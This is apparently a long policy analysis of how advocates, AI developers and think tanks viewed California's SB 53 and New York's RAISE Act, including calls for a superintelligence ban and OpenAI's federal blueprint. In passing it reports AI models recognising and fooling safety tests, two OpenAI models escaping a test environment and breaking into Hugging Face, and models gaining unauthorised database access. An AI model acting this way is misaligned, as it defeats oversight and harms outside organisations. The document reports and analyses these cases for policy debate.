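The author ended by listing five foundations that the federal bill would lay. The table applies that list to the state laws. The post does not discuss those laws, so the comparison is an inference from the statutes.

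| What the author valued in the federal bill | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that government can make evaluation of AI systems mandatory | Weak. Developers describe their own assessments, and the law prescribes no test. | Weak, for the same reason. |
| Technical capacity in government to assess AI | Little. The state's disaster agency receives reports but does not test models. | Some potential. A new office can write rules and consider further reporting. |
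| A precedent for imposing costs on AI development | Yes, though small: reporting duties and fines of up to $1 million. | Yes: similar duties, fines of up to $3 million, and a share of the office's costs. |
| Institutions that make the United States more credible in international talks | Doubtful, since a state does not negotiate treaties. | Doubtful, for the same reason. |
| Regular reporting that informs the federal government | Partly. Reports go to the state, which will publish an anonymised yearly summary. | Partly. Reports go to the state. |

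By this standard, the state laws are a modest version of something the author wanted. Someone could reasonably be excited about the federal bill and indifferent to SB 53, because the federal bill's biggest attraction is that government experts would examine the models.

Eleven days later the MIRI Technical Governance Team released a draft international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, mainly by limiting the scale of AI training and restricting some research. The earlier post had described the federal bill as a possible first step towards this kind of international coordination. So at least one person writing for the team's blog saw no conflict between supporting a disclosure bill and seeking a worldwide halt.

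### Useful but far too little

Michael Dickens (2026) states this view most carefully in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, posted on 8 June. He wants a strong international agreement banning superintelligent AI until it can be proven safe. Because such an agreement needs a great deal of political support, he asks how much good lighter rules could do in the meantime, naming SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples.

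He expects them to do little directly. Legally required safety tests have a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem in time, but he thinks an AI capable of killing everyone could also fool its testers. A test could still prevent harm if failing it forced the developer to shut the model down, but that would take a much stronger law than any he had seen legislators pass.

The indirect benefits matter more to Dickens. To enforce a ban, a government will first need to know who can build advanced AI, which requires some monitoring of developers or their hardware. Weak laws can also make a warning shot easier to notice, since frightening behaviour is more likely to become public if companies must publish their safety tests and employees can speak out. He adds that there might be no warning shot, and that nobody should rely on one.

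He calls mandatory publication of safety frameworks "only a minor win" because most frontier companies already publish them, the frameworks are nowhere near adequate to prevent extinction, and he expects companies to drop them when they become inconvenient. Requiring companies to follow their frameworks might help, or it might lead them to write frameworks that commit them to nothing.

SB 53 partly addresses the concern that developers can drop their frameworks. A large developer can no longer abandon its framework quietly, though it can still weaken the framework publicly and accept the criticism. The law does nothing about ineffective frameworks, since it leaves their content to the company.

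Dickens calls whistleblower protection a "free win", though he expects it ultimately to have little effect on extinction risk. People inside a company could reveal dangerous behaviour, which might increase political support for stronger rules. The two laws provide less protection than his description might suggest. SB 53's whistleblower section covers only some safety staff, and the RAISE Act has no such section.

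He is less impressed by incident reporting than by testing for dangerous capabilities, because reporting depends on luck. There may be no incidents before a catastrophe, nobody may detect them, or they may come too late to be useful. The state laws strengthen this objection. Most of the events that SB 53 covers count only once someone has been harmed, and New York's lawmakers dropped the reporting of near misses, which are more useful as warnings.

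He thinks many people in AI safety overrate testing for dangerous capabilities, but that it is still among the better things a light law can require. The results could inform policymakers now, and later laws could use them to trigger a shutdown. His reservations are that testing a model does not make it safe, that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that a published test gives companies a target to optimise for. One reader replied that investigators should compare several independent sources, such as adversarial tests, behaviour after release and repeat studies by separate teams, because it would be harder for a model to deceive all of them. A law that combined safety reports, incident reports and whistleblowers would allow a little of this comparison, although under SB 53 both kinds of report come from the company.

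Dickens disagrees with the Hawley-Blumenthal post about requiring companies to disclose large training runs in advance. A government that limits training needs to know about training runs, but he doesn't see what disclosure would accomplish without limits. The post supports disclosure so that the government would know what companies are developing. The disagreement seems to depend on whether officials would have the power and time to act on the information.

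Dickens supports SB 53 but thinks it will probably not prevent the disaster he fears. He concludes that weak regulations are good and is happy when legislators pass them, but that "strong regulations are a lot better", and he would rather work on those. He considers the arguments for his own view far from definitive and is sympathetic to people who think weak laws matter more at present.

Other halt advocates supported the laws too. Dickens says that many AI safety organisations issued statements in favour of these bills, and the title of the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* warmly welcomes a law of this kind. But halt groups did not lead the campaign. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits the multi-year effort to Wiener, Economic Security California Action itself, Encode and the "Safe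 AI Project" (apparently the Secure AI Project in the legislature's records), all of them incrementalists.

ControlAI's view of the laws is harder to determine. On the front page of its site, *Superintelligent AI*, the group compares the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war and proposes to prevent it by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI. The page also features a December 2025 Guardian report about scores of British parliamentarians joining a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems, so the group evidently has some interest in regulation too. ControlAI's demand for prohibition does not reveal what it thinks of a state disclosure law, since the Future of Life Institute wanted both a prohibition and such a law.

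Halt groups and incrementalists have been willing to appear together. ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement in favour of keeping humans in charge of AI. So did the Economic Security Project, the national organisation linked to SB 53's co-sponsor, along with trade unions and religious groups. We can infer little from such a broad coalition about any member's view of a particular statute, but it suggests that the two camps did not treat each other as opponents.

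### A distraction from stronger measures

MIRI does not seem to have argued that SB 53 or the RAISE Act distracted from the pursuit of a treaty. That would be a natural objection for a halt advocate: if only a treaty would work, and time is short, then every month spent on a disclosure law is lost. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy points towards this argument, since MIRI insisted there that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown would do. Its choice of what to work on is equally consistent with thinking the laws a distraction and with thinking them worthwhile but leaving them to others.

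Dickens partly accepts the objection. He thinks time spent campaigning for weak rules would probably be better spent on strong ones, but he distinguishes campaigning for a bill from supporting it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were not competing with a stronger bill, so publicly supporting them did not draw support away from one. An organisation that spends most of its time on strong measures can issue a statement of support with little effort. The main drawback he sees is a muddled message, because people may wonder why someone who wants a global halt is asking for transparency rules. He expects most people to understand, though he admits that some may not.

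The distinction is sensible, but an earlier version of each bill was stronger: New York's included a bar on deployment, and California's included audits. A halt advocate who said only "pass the bill" would have had no influence over which version passed. Fighting for the deployment bar would have been more valuable, though also more likely to fail.

Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, has made a related argument on the Effective Altruism Forum against safety-minded people taking jobs at AI companies in the hope of influencing them from within. Her generous guess was that one researcher in ten would keep their original purpose, while the others would absorb the company's values or simply add to its talent. She also gave existing but undeveloped ideas a chance as low as 5 per cent of making superintelligence safe without a slowdown or a stop. She sees technical work inside companies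 as a distraction from building a public movement to pause AI.

These remarks are not a judgement on SB 53, but they bear on its whistleblower section. Elmore agreed that knowing what the companies were doing, and being able to blow the whistle, would be very useful, but doubted that employees bound by confidentiality agreements would ever tell anyone. California's law partly addresses this by forbidding companies to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It cannot help if employees see nothing to report because they have come to share their employer's outlook.

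Around the time the California legislature passed SB 53, some activists began hunger strikes outside AI companies, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter. They evidently thought the danger was urgent, but the strikes don't show whether they considered the bill a waste of time.

### Harmful

A weak law could leave the world worse off if it took the place of a stronger one. Dickens lists this as a possible downside and calls it "regulation fatigue", meaning that legislators may feel existing rules are enough. He finds the evidence unclear on whether weak laws lead to stronger ones or prevent them.

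The most specific version of this worry was about SB 53's audits, which an earlier version of the bill required from 2030. One participant in an online discussion thought that bill was "almost good" but possibly very harmful because the audits would start so late. By 2030, the participant argued, AI might already have killed everyone or taken so much control that audits no longer mattered, and lawmakers who saw an existing requirement might not impose an earlier one. Another participant replied that the delay was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow, and that Congress or another state could still require audits sooner. Wiener then removed the audit requirement altogether, which was presumably not what the first participant wanted, since they thought mandatory audits were better than none.

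Participants in the same discussion also discussed CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for AI research. SB 53 sets up a board to plan it. Economic Security California Action celebrated the prospect of wider access to computing power. The participant who worried about the audits thought CalCompute slightly harmful, because it would increase demand for AI and so leave a little less time before dangerous systems arrived. Another participant replied that the bill provided no money for a cluster, only a board to explore the idea. Neither of them thought CalCompute important enough to decide whether the law was worth having.

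The strongest claims that weak regulation does harm concern federal law and come mostly from people who are not known to want a halt. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, an essay from the 2025 fight over a proposed ban on state AI laws, argues that weak regulation can be as harmful as none if it legitimises the industry's behaviour. The essay was criticising a federal standard that would be written to suit AI companies and would override state laws, so its argument is a reason to protect those laws.

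But a state law can become the model for a weak federal one. ARI called SB 53 a first step towards transparency and opposed making it the national standard, quoting Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough". If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode state law, no state could add the audits that California dropped or restore the deployment bar that New York repealed. The federal law would impose duties that the leading developers had largely met before 2025. A halt advocate could therefore welcome SB 53 in California but have good reason to oppose the same text as federal law.

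## Why did the Future of Life Institute praise SB 53 and also call for a ban?

The Future of Life Institute applauded SB 53 in October 2025 and, less than three weeks later, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Neither text refers to the other's subject, so we have to look at the institute's newsletters, its fights with Congress and the White House, and its leaders' later statements to see how it reconciled the two positions.

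### Two demands in one month

On 3 October, Michael Kleinman, who heads US policy at the Future of Life Institute, called the signing "a landmark moment" but said more work remained. In his view, lawmakers had begun to apply to AI the kind of basic protections that already cover medicines, aircraft and "your local sandwich shop". He cited polling in which 82 per cent of Republicans wanted limits on what AI may do. Until Congress passed strong federal standards, he said, states run by either party would have to keep filling the gap.

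The comparison makes the law sound stricter than it is. A drug company must convince a regulator that its product is safe before selling it, while SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own precautions and follow them. Kleinman also wanted federal standards to protect "our children, our communities and our jobs", none of which is the law's main focus. He did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

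The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and once there is "strong public buy-in". In a note above the text, the institute lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

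The institute said it wanted the statement to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. It did not specify who would impose the prohibition, how they would enforce it, or how anyone would measure consensus or buy-in. The statement is therefore closer to a show of opinion than a draft law, and people could sign it without agreeing on a treaty or statute.

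That probably helped the institute attract such a varied group of signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the entrepreneurs Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute reported more than 120,000 signatures by late November, although the statement's own page has shown 71,390.

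The institute published a national poll with the statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, the launch announcement with a later date, reports that 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, concluded from the second figure that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, since someone can dislike unregulated development and still want their own country to develop superintelligence first.

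The institute evidently saw no conflict between praising SB 53 and calling for a ban. In its October newsletter, it reported the statement and SB 53 as two of the month's three main items and said it hoped the rest of the country would look to California as an example.

### The RAISE Act and the fight over state authority

The Future of Life Institute welcomed New York's law just as warmly, calling it "a huge win" in *Wrapping up 2025*. But the provisions it listed, such as penalties starting at $1 million and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, came from the replacement that Hochul had negotiated, not from the text she had signed. The institute did not mention that the replacement would remove the bar on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the clause in either law that came closest to what the institute itself was asking for. The newsletter item was short,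 which may explain the omission.

The institute also campaigned against federal attempts to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The institute released a video advertisement against the moratorium, and in *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025) it celebrated the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the measure. Tegmark called the proposal a "Big Tech power grab". Jason Van Beek, the institute's chief government affairs officer, said that a nail salon in Washington would have more rules to follow than the AI companies.

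That November, AI companies pressed Congress to put a similar clause into the annual defence bill. The Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) asked readers to write to their representatives and warned that the clause would leave states unable to deal with job loss, harm to children, surveillance, discrimination and loss of control. Congress rejected the clause. In December, Trump instead issued his executive order, which directed federal agencies to discourage "burdensome" state laws through means such as lawsuits or withheld funding. Kleinman called the order "a gift for Silicon Valley oligarchs" and said it had no democratic mandate.

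Kleinman had defended state laws "unless and until" strong federal standards existed, not on the principle that states should regulate AI. He would presumably accept a federal law that replaced them if it were strong enough, but he objected to Congress removing them and putting little or nothing in their place.

### How the two demands fit together

The institute may have supported SB 53 as a step towards the ban, but unlike Barnett and Scher at MIRI, it did not present either state law as groundwork for an off switch. It did see state bills as a sequence. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, it wrote in *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech* that "this is only the beginning" and that the campaign had prepared the way for similar efforts. The goal it described there was an industry that the public could hold to its commitments, not a halt. After SB 53, Kleinman named federal safety standards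 as the next step.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, came closer to combining regulation with a halt in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. The institute held a contest for creative work based on the essay. One winning entry explains the essay's four measures for preventing uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, and another has players decide on limits to computing power, AI autonomy, liability and global collaboration. A legislature could enact limits on computing power and rules on liability, but SB 53 contains neither.

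Perhaps the law and the ban address different risks. Aguirre's study *Control Inversion*, which the Future of Life Institute summarised in November 2025, concludes that superintelligence built on the current path would not be under meaningful human control and would absorb power from its creators instead of giving it to them. If so, no safety framework could make building it acceptable. Tegmark, meanwhile, was promoting helpful "tool AI", which would presumably still need ordinary rules. The institute could consistently want to regulate the tools and prohibit superintelligence.

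This explains much of the institute's work. In the same October newsletter, it praised SB 243, a California law that requires chatbots to have better safeguards against suicide and to remind children that they are not talking to a person. But it doesn't explain the support for SB 53 well. That law is about catastrophes, including models that evade human control, and a company building superintelligence would have to comply with it. The institute had named loss of control among the problems that states should be free to address. It distinguished between kinds of AI more than kinds of harm, and SB 53 applies to both kinds of AI.

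The record better fits a simpler explanation, that the institute supports nearly any binding rule on AI companies. It praised SB 1047 for being "balanced, light-touch" and then praised SB 53, which was much lighter. It also praised New York's law after the governor agreed to weaken it. The institute was almost equally enthusiastic about all three, though they varied widely in strictness. However, it does oppose rules that would reduce companies' existing obligations to the public. In 2026 it attacked a draft federal bill from Anthropic partly because the bill would weaken state efforts.

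Russell suggested how a ban could belong to the same programme as SB 53. In the launch announcement, he said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. This resembles Kleinman's comparison with medicines. A company may not sell a drug until it has shown the drug is safe, and under the statement nobody could build superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely. SB 53 would then be a very weak version of the same idea, requiring developers at least to explain themselves.

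Russell's reading leaves out the second condition, strong public support, which a drug doesn't need before a regulator approves it. Aguirre seems to value consent for its own sake. He complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". The institute has also used the word "ban", which Russell rejected. Its newsletter told readers that 65,000 people had signed "to Ban the Development of Superintelligence".

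### The institute's line through 2026

The institute kept working at state level. In February 2026 it began Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules, and in March it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies on harm from AI companions. Its June newsletter, *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, announced that Illinois had passed "America's strongest AI safety bill". That law follows California's and New York's but adds yearly independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The institute was therefore still treating state laws as progress in mid-2026, and it ranked Illinois's law above the two earlier ones.

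The Future of Life Institute was turning its attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build their own successors. In June, Anthropic warned of the dangers and raised the possibility of a pause. Aguirre responded in the institute's *Statement: Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that AI companies were recognising the need for a pause or slowdown in certain kinds of development, and that this "should give everyone hope".

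In September, several heads of state called for international control of frontier AI. Mark Brakel, the institute's global policy director, responded in *Statement: We must pressure AI companies* (2026). He called for "independent, binding oversight" and welcomed a proposal from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for on-site safety inspectors as one of several "excellent first steps". He insisted that governments must not shield the companies from liability, and said they should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had made it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware verification so that the United States and China could one day reach a deal.

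Here the institute described a path from modest measures to an international agreement, but the path did not include state disclosure laws. Brakel also said AI companies "cannot be trusted to police themselves". He did not mention SB 53, which lets each company write the framework it must then follow. Someone who holds his view could support the law but could hardly think it sufficient.

After the midterm elections, Kleinman said in *Statement: The pro-human movement is winning* (2026) that Americans in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. He wanted "strong and effective guardrails" and complained about companion apps for children, the replacement of workers and unwanted data centres. He named neither state law and did not mention superintelligence.

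Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) were more cautious about the results. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, they report that pro-regulation candidates won all six races in which one political committee spent money to support them, but say it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional elections. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues, such as government corruption and the cost of living.

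By 18 November, Aguirre no longer sounded hopeful about Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said the company's safety commitments were "not worth the blogs they are posted on". He urged it to immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to push for binding legislation that would make its competitors stop too. Tegmark accused Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while boasting to investors that self-improvement was its "competitive advantage".

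New evidence probably explains part of the change. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its share offering that its model Claude was writing over 90 per cent of the company's code. But the institute also condemned Anthropic for abandoning a promise to pause unsafe development, which the company had done in February, before Aguirre's friendlier statement in June. The coming share sale gave critics a good opportunity to revive older complaints.

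The institute described Anthropic's lobbying selectively. It said that the company had withheld support from SB 1047 until legislators removed key provisions, and that experts had overwhelmingly criticised the company's leaked draft bill, but it left out Anthropic's support for SB 53. Aguirre and Tegmark had also joined MIRI's Soares in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories did not specify which regulation they meant. The draft bill seems a likelier target than SB 53, which closely resembles Anthropic's own proposal. If they did mean SB 53, the institute's leaders were condemning the company for promoting a law that their own organisation had called a landmark.

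The institute did not cite SB 53 or the RAISE Act as progress in any of its main statements that autumn, though it had not withdrawn its praise for either. It still defended state laws, criticizing Anthropic's bill in part for weakening "state efforts." But by then it was asking for inspectors and a legal stop to recursive self-improvement, which neither law provides for.

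## How did developers and policy groups read the laws?

After Newsom signed SB 53, most of the large companies it regulates commented favorably on it, and the groups that had campaigned for it were delighted. Some saw it as the first of several laws, while others were pleased that it required so little. By June 2026, OpenAI was praising it as the basis for a federal law that would override it.

### Anthropic's endorsement

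Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. It did so on 8 September 2025, three weeks before the signing, having already made the general case for disclosure in a July proposal. Anthropic (2025) would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state ones, but did not think AI development would pause until Washington agreed on one. It liked SB 53 better than the earlier SB 1047 because SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than the technical requirements SB 1047 had set.

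Anthropic's main argument was about competition. It wrote that as models become more powerful, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with one another. If the law makes all of them disclose, none can gain an advantage by withholding information. The argument is more convincing for disclosure than for safety, since a company can still save money by testing less.

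Anthropic also named three things it wanted improved. It called the threshold of 10^26 computing operations an acceptable start, but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and said publishing such detail had strengthened its own work. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed. The law Newsom signed kept the threshold and, unlike New York's amended act, gave no agency the power to write rules.

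Anthropic's list did not include independent audits, though Wiener had only recently taken them out of the bill. Nolan (2025) reports in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* that after the signing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the law would give everyone better data about AI systems and the companies building them. Clark also told KQED that it would create "real accountability". The claim about data is easier to defend than the one about accountability, because the law sets a maximum fine of $1 million and requires no routine check on what companies publish.

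### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI had not endorsed the bill, but once it became law, the company said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". It was probably referring to a little-noticed clause on incident reporting. As Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a sufficiently similar federal rule as equivalent, and a company that follows that rule then meets the state's requirement.

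OpenAI had explained what it meant by harmonization in an August letter to Newsom, which asked California not to duplicate rules that companies already faced elsewhere (OpenAI, 2025). It had just announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, and it had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models for national security risks. So OpenAI was praising SB 53 largely because it fit with other rules. It welcomed the RAISE Act for similar reasons in December. Andrews reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, still wanted a single national standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction".

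Meta said that it supported "balanced AI regulation" and that SB 53 was a positive step towards it. KQED took this as a sign that other developers had come to support Wiener's effort. That reading is too generous, because Meta was commenting on a bill that had already become law. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* gave a more careful account, describing the industry's reactions as mixed.

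Google seems to have made no public comment on either signing.

### OpenAI's plan for a federal law

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI argued in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for Congress, that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 showed a "meaningful consensus" on how to govern frontier AI. Under the strategy it called "reverse federalism", the states work out a common set of rules and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. OpenAI wrote that the state laws should be the foundation of federal legislation and "not its endpoint".

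The federal law OpenAI wanted would keep safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It would add a yearly independent audit, as in Illinois, and require companies to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. Developers would also have to implement appropriate safeguards and explain why any remaining risk was acceptable, a duty similar to one New York's lawmakers had repealed in March. OpenAI also wanted companies to track and report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and said the law should not give companies a blanket exemption from liability for severe harm.

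CAISI would become the main federal institution for frontier AI. Once it had the staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test both the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings along with its response. But CAISI could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI-approved independent assessors would also visit the largest developers periodically to check for things that pre-release tests can miss, such as how a company uses powerful models internally.

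Under this system, Congress would override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still regulate other areas, including the protection of young people, electricity and environmental policy. In OpenAI's view, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would therefore have served their purpose once Congress had copied and extended them.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the plan line by line in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan worried most that Congress could override the state laws before the federal system worked. Congress can override state law quickly, but developing evaluation methods and training assessors could take years. OpenAI made preemption conditional on the federal framework being in place, but it did not specify who would decide when it was.

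Khan also found that OpenAI had left important terms undefined, including "severe risk", which several of the duties depend on. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents it covers. Auditors would check each year only whether a company had followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Khan suggested that, with only about five frontier companies to assess, the government might do the job faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

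Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a plan for a testing regime modelled on aviation safety. Unlike OpenAI's, it would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. This went well beyond the disclosure law Anthropic had endorsed nine months earlier. But in Khan's account, neither plan would let the government stop a company from training a model, a power many halt advocates want it to have.

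In July, OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed three core elements the company wanted in state laws in the meantime: safety frameworks with published risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane argued that states passing laws with these elements would create a national standard in practice, even if Congress did nothing. He accepted that legislators often add other provisions to win votes, but warned that too many would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules. He also warned against "mission creep", meaning states taking on national security decisions or highly technical reviews of models.

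SB 53 falls short of this list because it doesn't require audits. It also goes beyond it by protecting whistleblowers, which Lehane wanted in a federal law but did not include among his three elements for states.

Five weeks later OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53 that were not on the list either. In July two of its unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, presumably because most of those rules apply only when someone has been hurt. OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation, and watch for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger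 cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

OpenAI's blueprint proposed incident reports only for deployed models, so a federal law based on it would not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack either.

Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the request because policymakers still find it surprising that a model can be dangerous before its release. He was less impressed by the slogan "reverse federalism", which he wrote "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, saw a possible commercial motive. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the new duties would be expensive and that smaller developers would find it harder to pay for them. This would matter mainly if legislators extended the duties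 to more companies, since SB 53's heavier requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, whatever OpenAI's motives.

### What the sponsors thought they had won

SB 53's sponsors devoted much of their praise for the law to reassuring the industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode called it a win for California "and the AI industry as a whole" because it provided oversight of the most powerful models without burdening startups. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said California had shown it could lead on AI safety "without stifling progress".

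Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law could squeeze out startups and lead to 50 different sets of state rules. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, called the worry about startups "overblown" in an interview with Nolan. He said no tiny startup could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a model large enough for the law to apply. According to Woodside, the law requires incident reports, whistleblower protections and "a very basic level of transparency" from developers of such models, and reserves its remaining duties for companies above the revenue threshold. His description is accurate, and a critic who thought the law was too weak could have given the same one.

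The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, cared at least as much about who benefits from AI as about catastrophic risk. Its representative, Teri Olle, mentioned the transparency and safety standards briefly and said more about CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Olle hoped it would let Californians build AI tools for public problems, so that the benefits would not go only to "a handful of tech corporations and their investors". Others in the coalition, more than 20 technology and youth safety organisations, told Newsom that children might be safer today if social media had started out with similar guardrails.

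Wiener explained how SB 53 was supposed to work in an October interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He contrasted it with SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and exposed a company to liability if it failed to test and something went wrong. "That didn't fly," he said, so SB 53 only requires companies to be open about what they do. Alan Rozenshtein, one of the hosts, raised a possible loophole, that a company could simply announce it had no safety policy. Wiener confirmed that it could, but he was relying on the public reaction to deter companies from trying and expected that few or none would.

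So in its own author's view, the law relies heavily on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment. That may be enough to restrain a company that already advertises its caution, but it would have less effect on one that didn't mind the criticism.

Wiener predicted "pretty good compliance", though he expected arguments over how much companies could redact as trade secrets. He also thought people underrated the whistleblower section, because it protects people who report dangers that break no law, whereas existing protection depended on reporting a violation. He seems to have misremembered one detail when he said that smaller developers must publish a summary of their safety policies. The final text requires them to provide only basic facts about each new model.

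### Carnegie's case for gathering evidence

Singer and Phillips-Robins, both then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, developed the theory behind the laws most fully. Singer had been a lead writer of the California working group's report, so he was partly judging his own idea. In their October 2025 analysis, they called SB 53 a blueprint that other states, foreign governments or a future Congress could use for transparency measures that generate evidence.

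They acknowledged how much evidence the law might miss. It sets "a high bar" for reporting an incident, well above the one in earlier drafts of SB 53 or in the RAISE bill then on Hochul's desk. This spares companies some work, but governments may learn too little to deal with later harms. The computing threshold was another weakness, since outside analysts believed only a few models had passed it by then. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had not, even though CAISI's tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models.

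Singer and Phillips-Robins also thought that SB 53 might help the RAISE Act's supporters, who could now argue that New York should at least match California. New York did match California, but by weakening its own bill. In their second analysis, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026), they supposed that Hochul had pushed for California's text because it was less likely to provoke the industry. They still considered the result useful, because many people had feared a flood of conflicting state laws, and that had not happened, at least in frontier AI.

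In the same article, Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that it was unclear what the states were supposed to do with companies' risk reports after receiving them, since neither law provides a method for analysing safety incidents or reports on internal use. This is the most serious problem for their own theory, because reports that nobody can interpret are little help to a legislature. They concluded that enforcement would determine whether the laws produced real accountability or were "merely symbolic".

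Carnegie returned to the subject in November 2026 with a long guide to carrying out the law, with Singer as lead writer. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*. AI changes so quickly that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is meant to help by giving legislators information while they decide. They argue that the case for deciding soon had grown stronger because risks that were once hypothetical had been documented. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

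Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They also say the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check what companies claim. That describes the working group's proposal better than SB 53, which has no audits. California could make up some of the difference through its early decisions, such as how detailed a safety framework has to be.

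Cuéllar, who had helped lead the working group, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, went to OpenAI, and Michael Chen, one of its writers, went to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

### Why ARI opposed SB 53 as a federal law

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made the most detailed case that disclosure was not enough. In November 2025, while AI companies were pressing Congress to override state laws, ARI argued that SB 53 was a good first step for California but "woefully inadequate" for the country. It first cited developers' own statements from that year. Several had said their latest models increased the risk of biological threats, and several had reported people using their models for cyberattacks.

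ARI's first concern was that nobody checks whether companies keep their commitments. It quoted the California working group, which had written that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry, where companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. ARI expected that without independent checks, the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It noted that legislators from both parties had introduced bills in Illinois and Michigan that included third-party audits.

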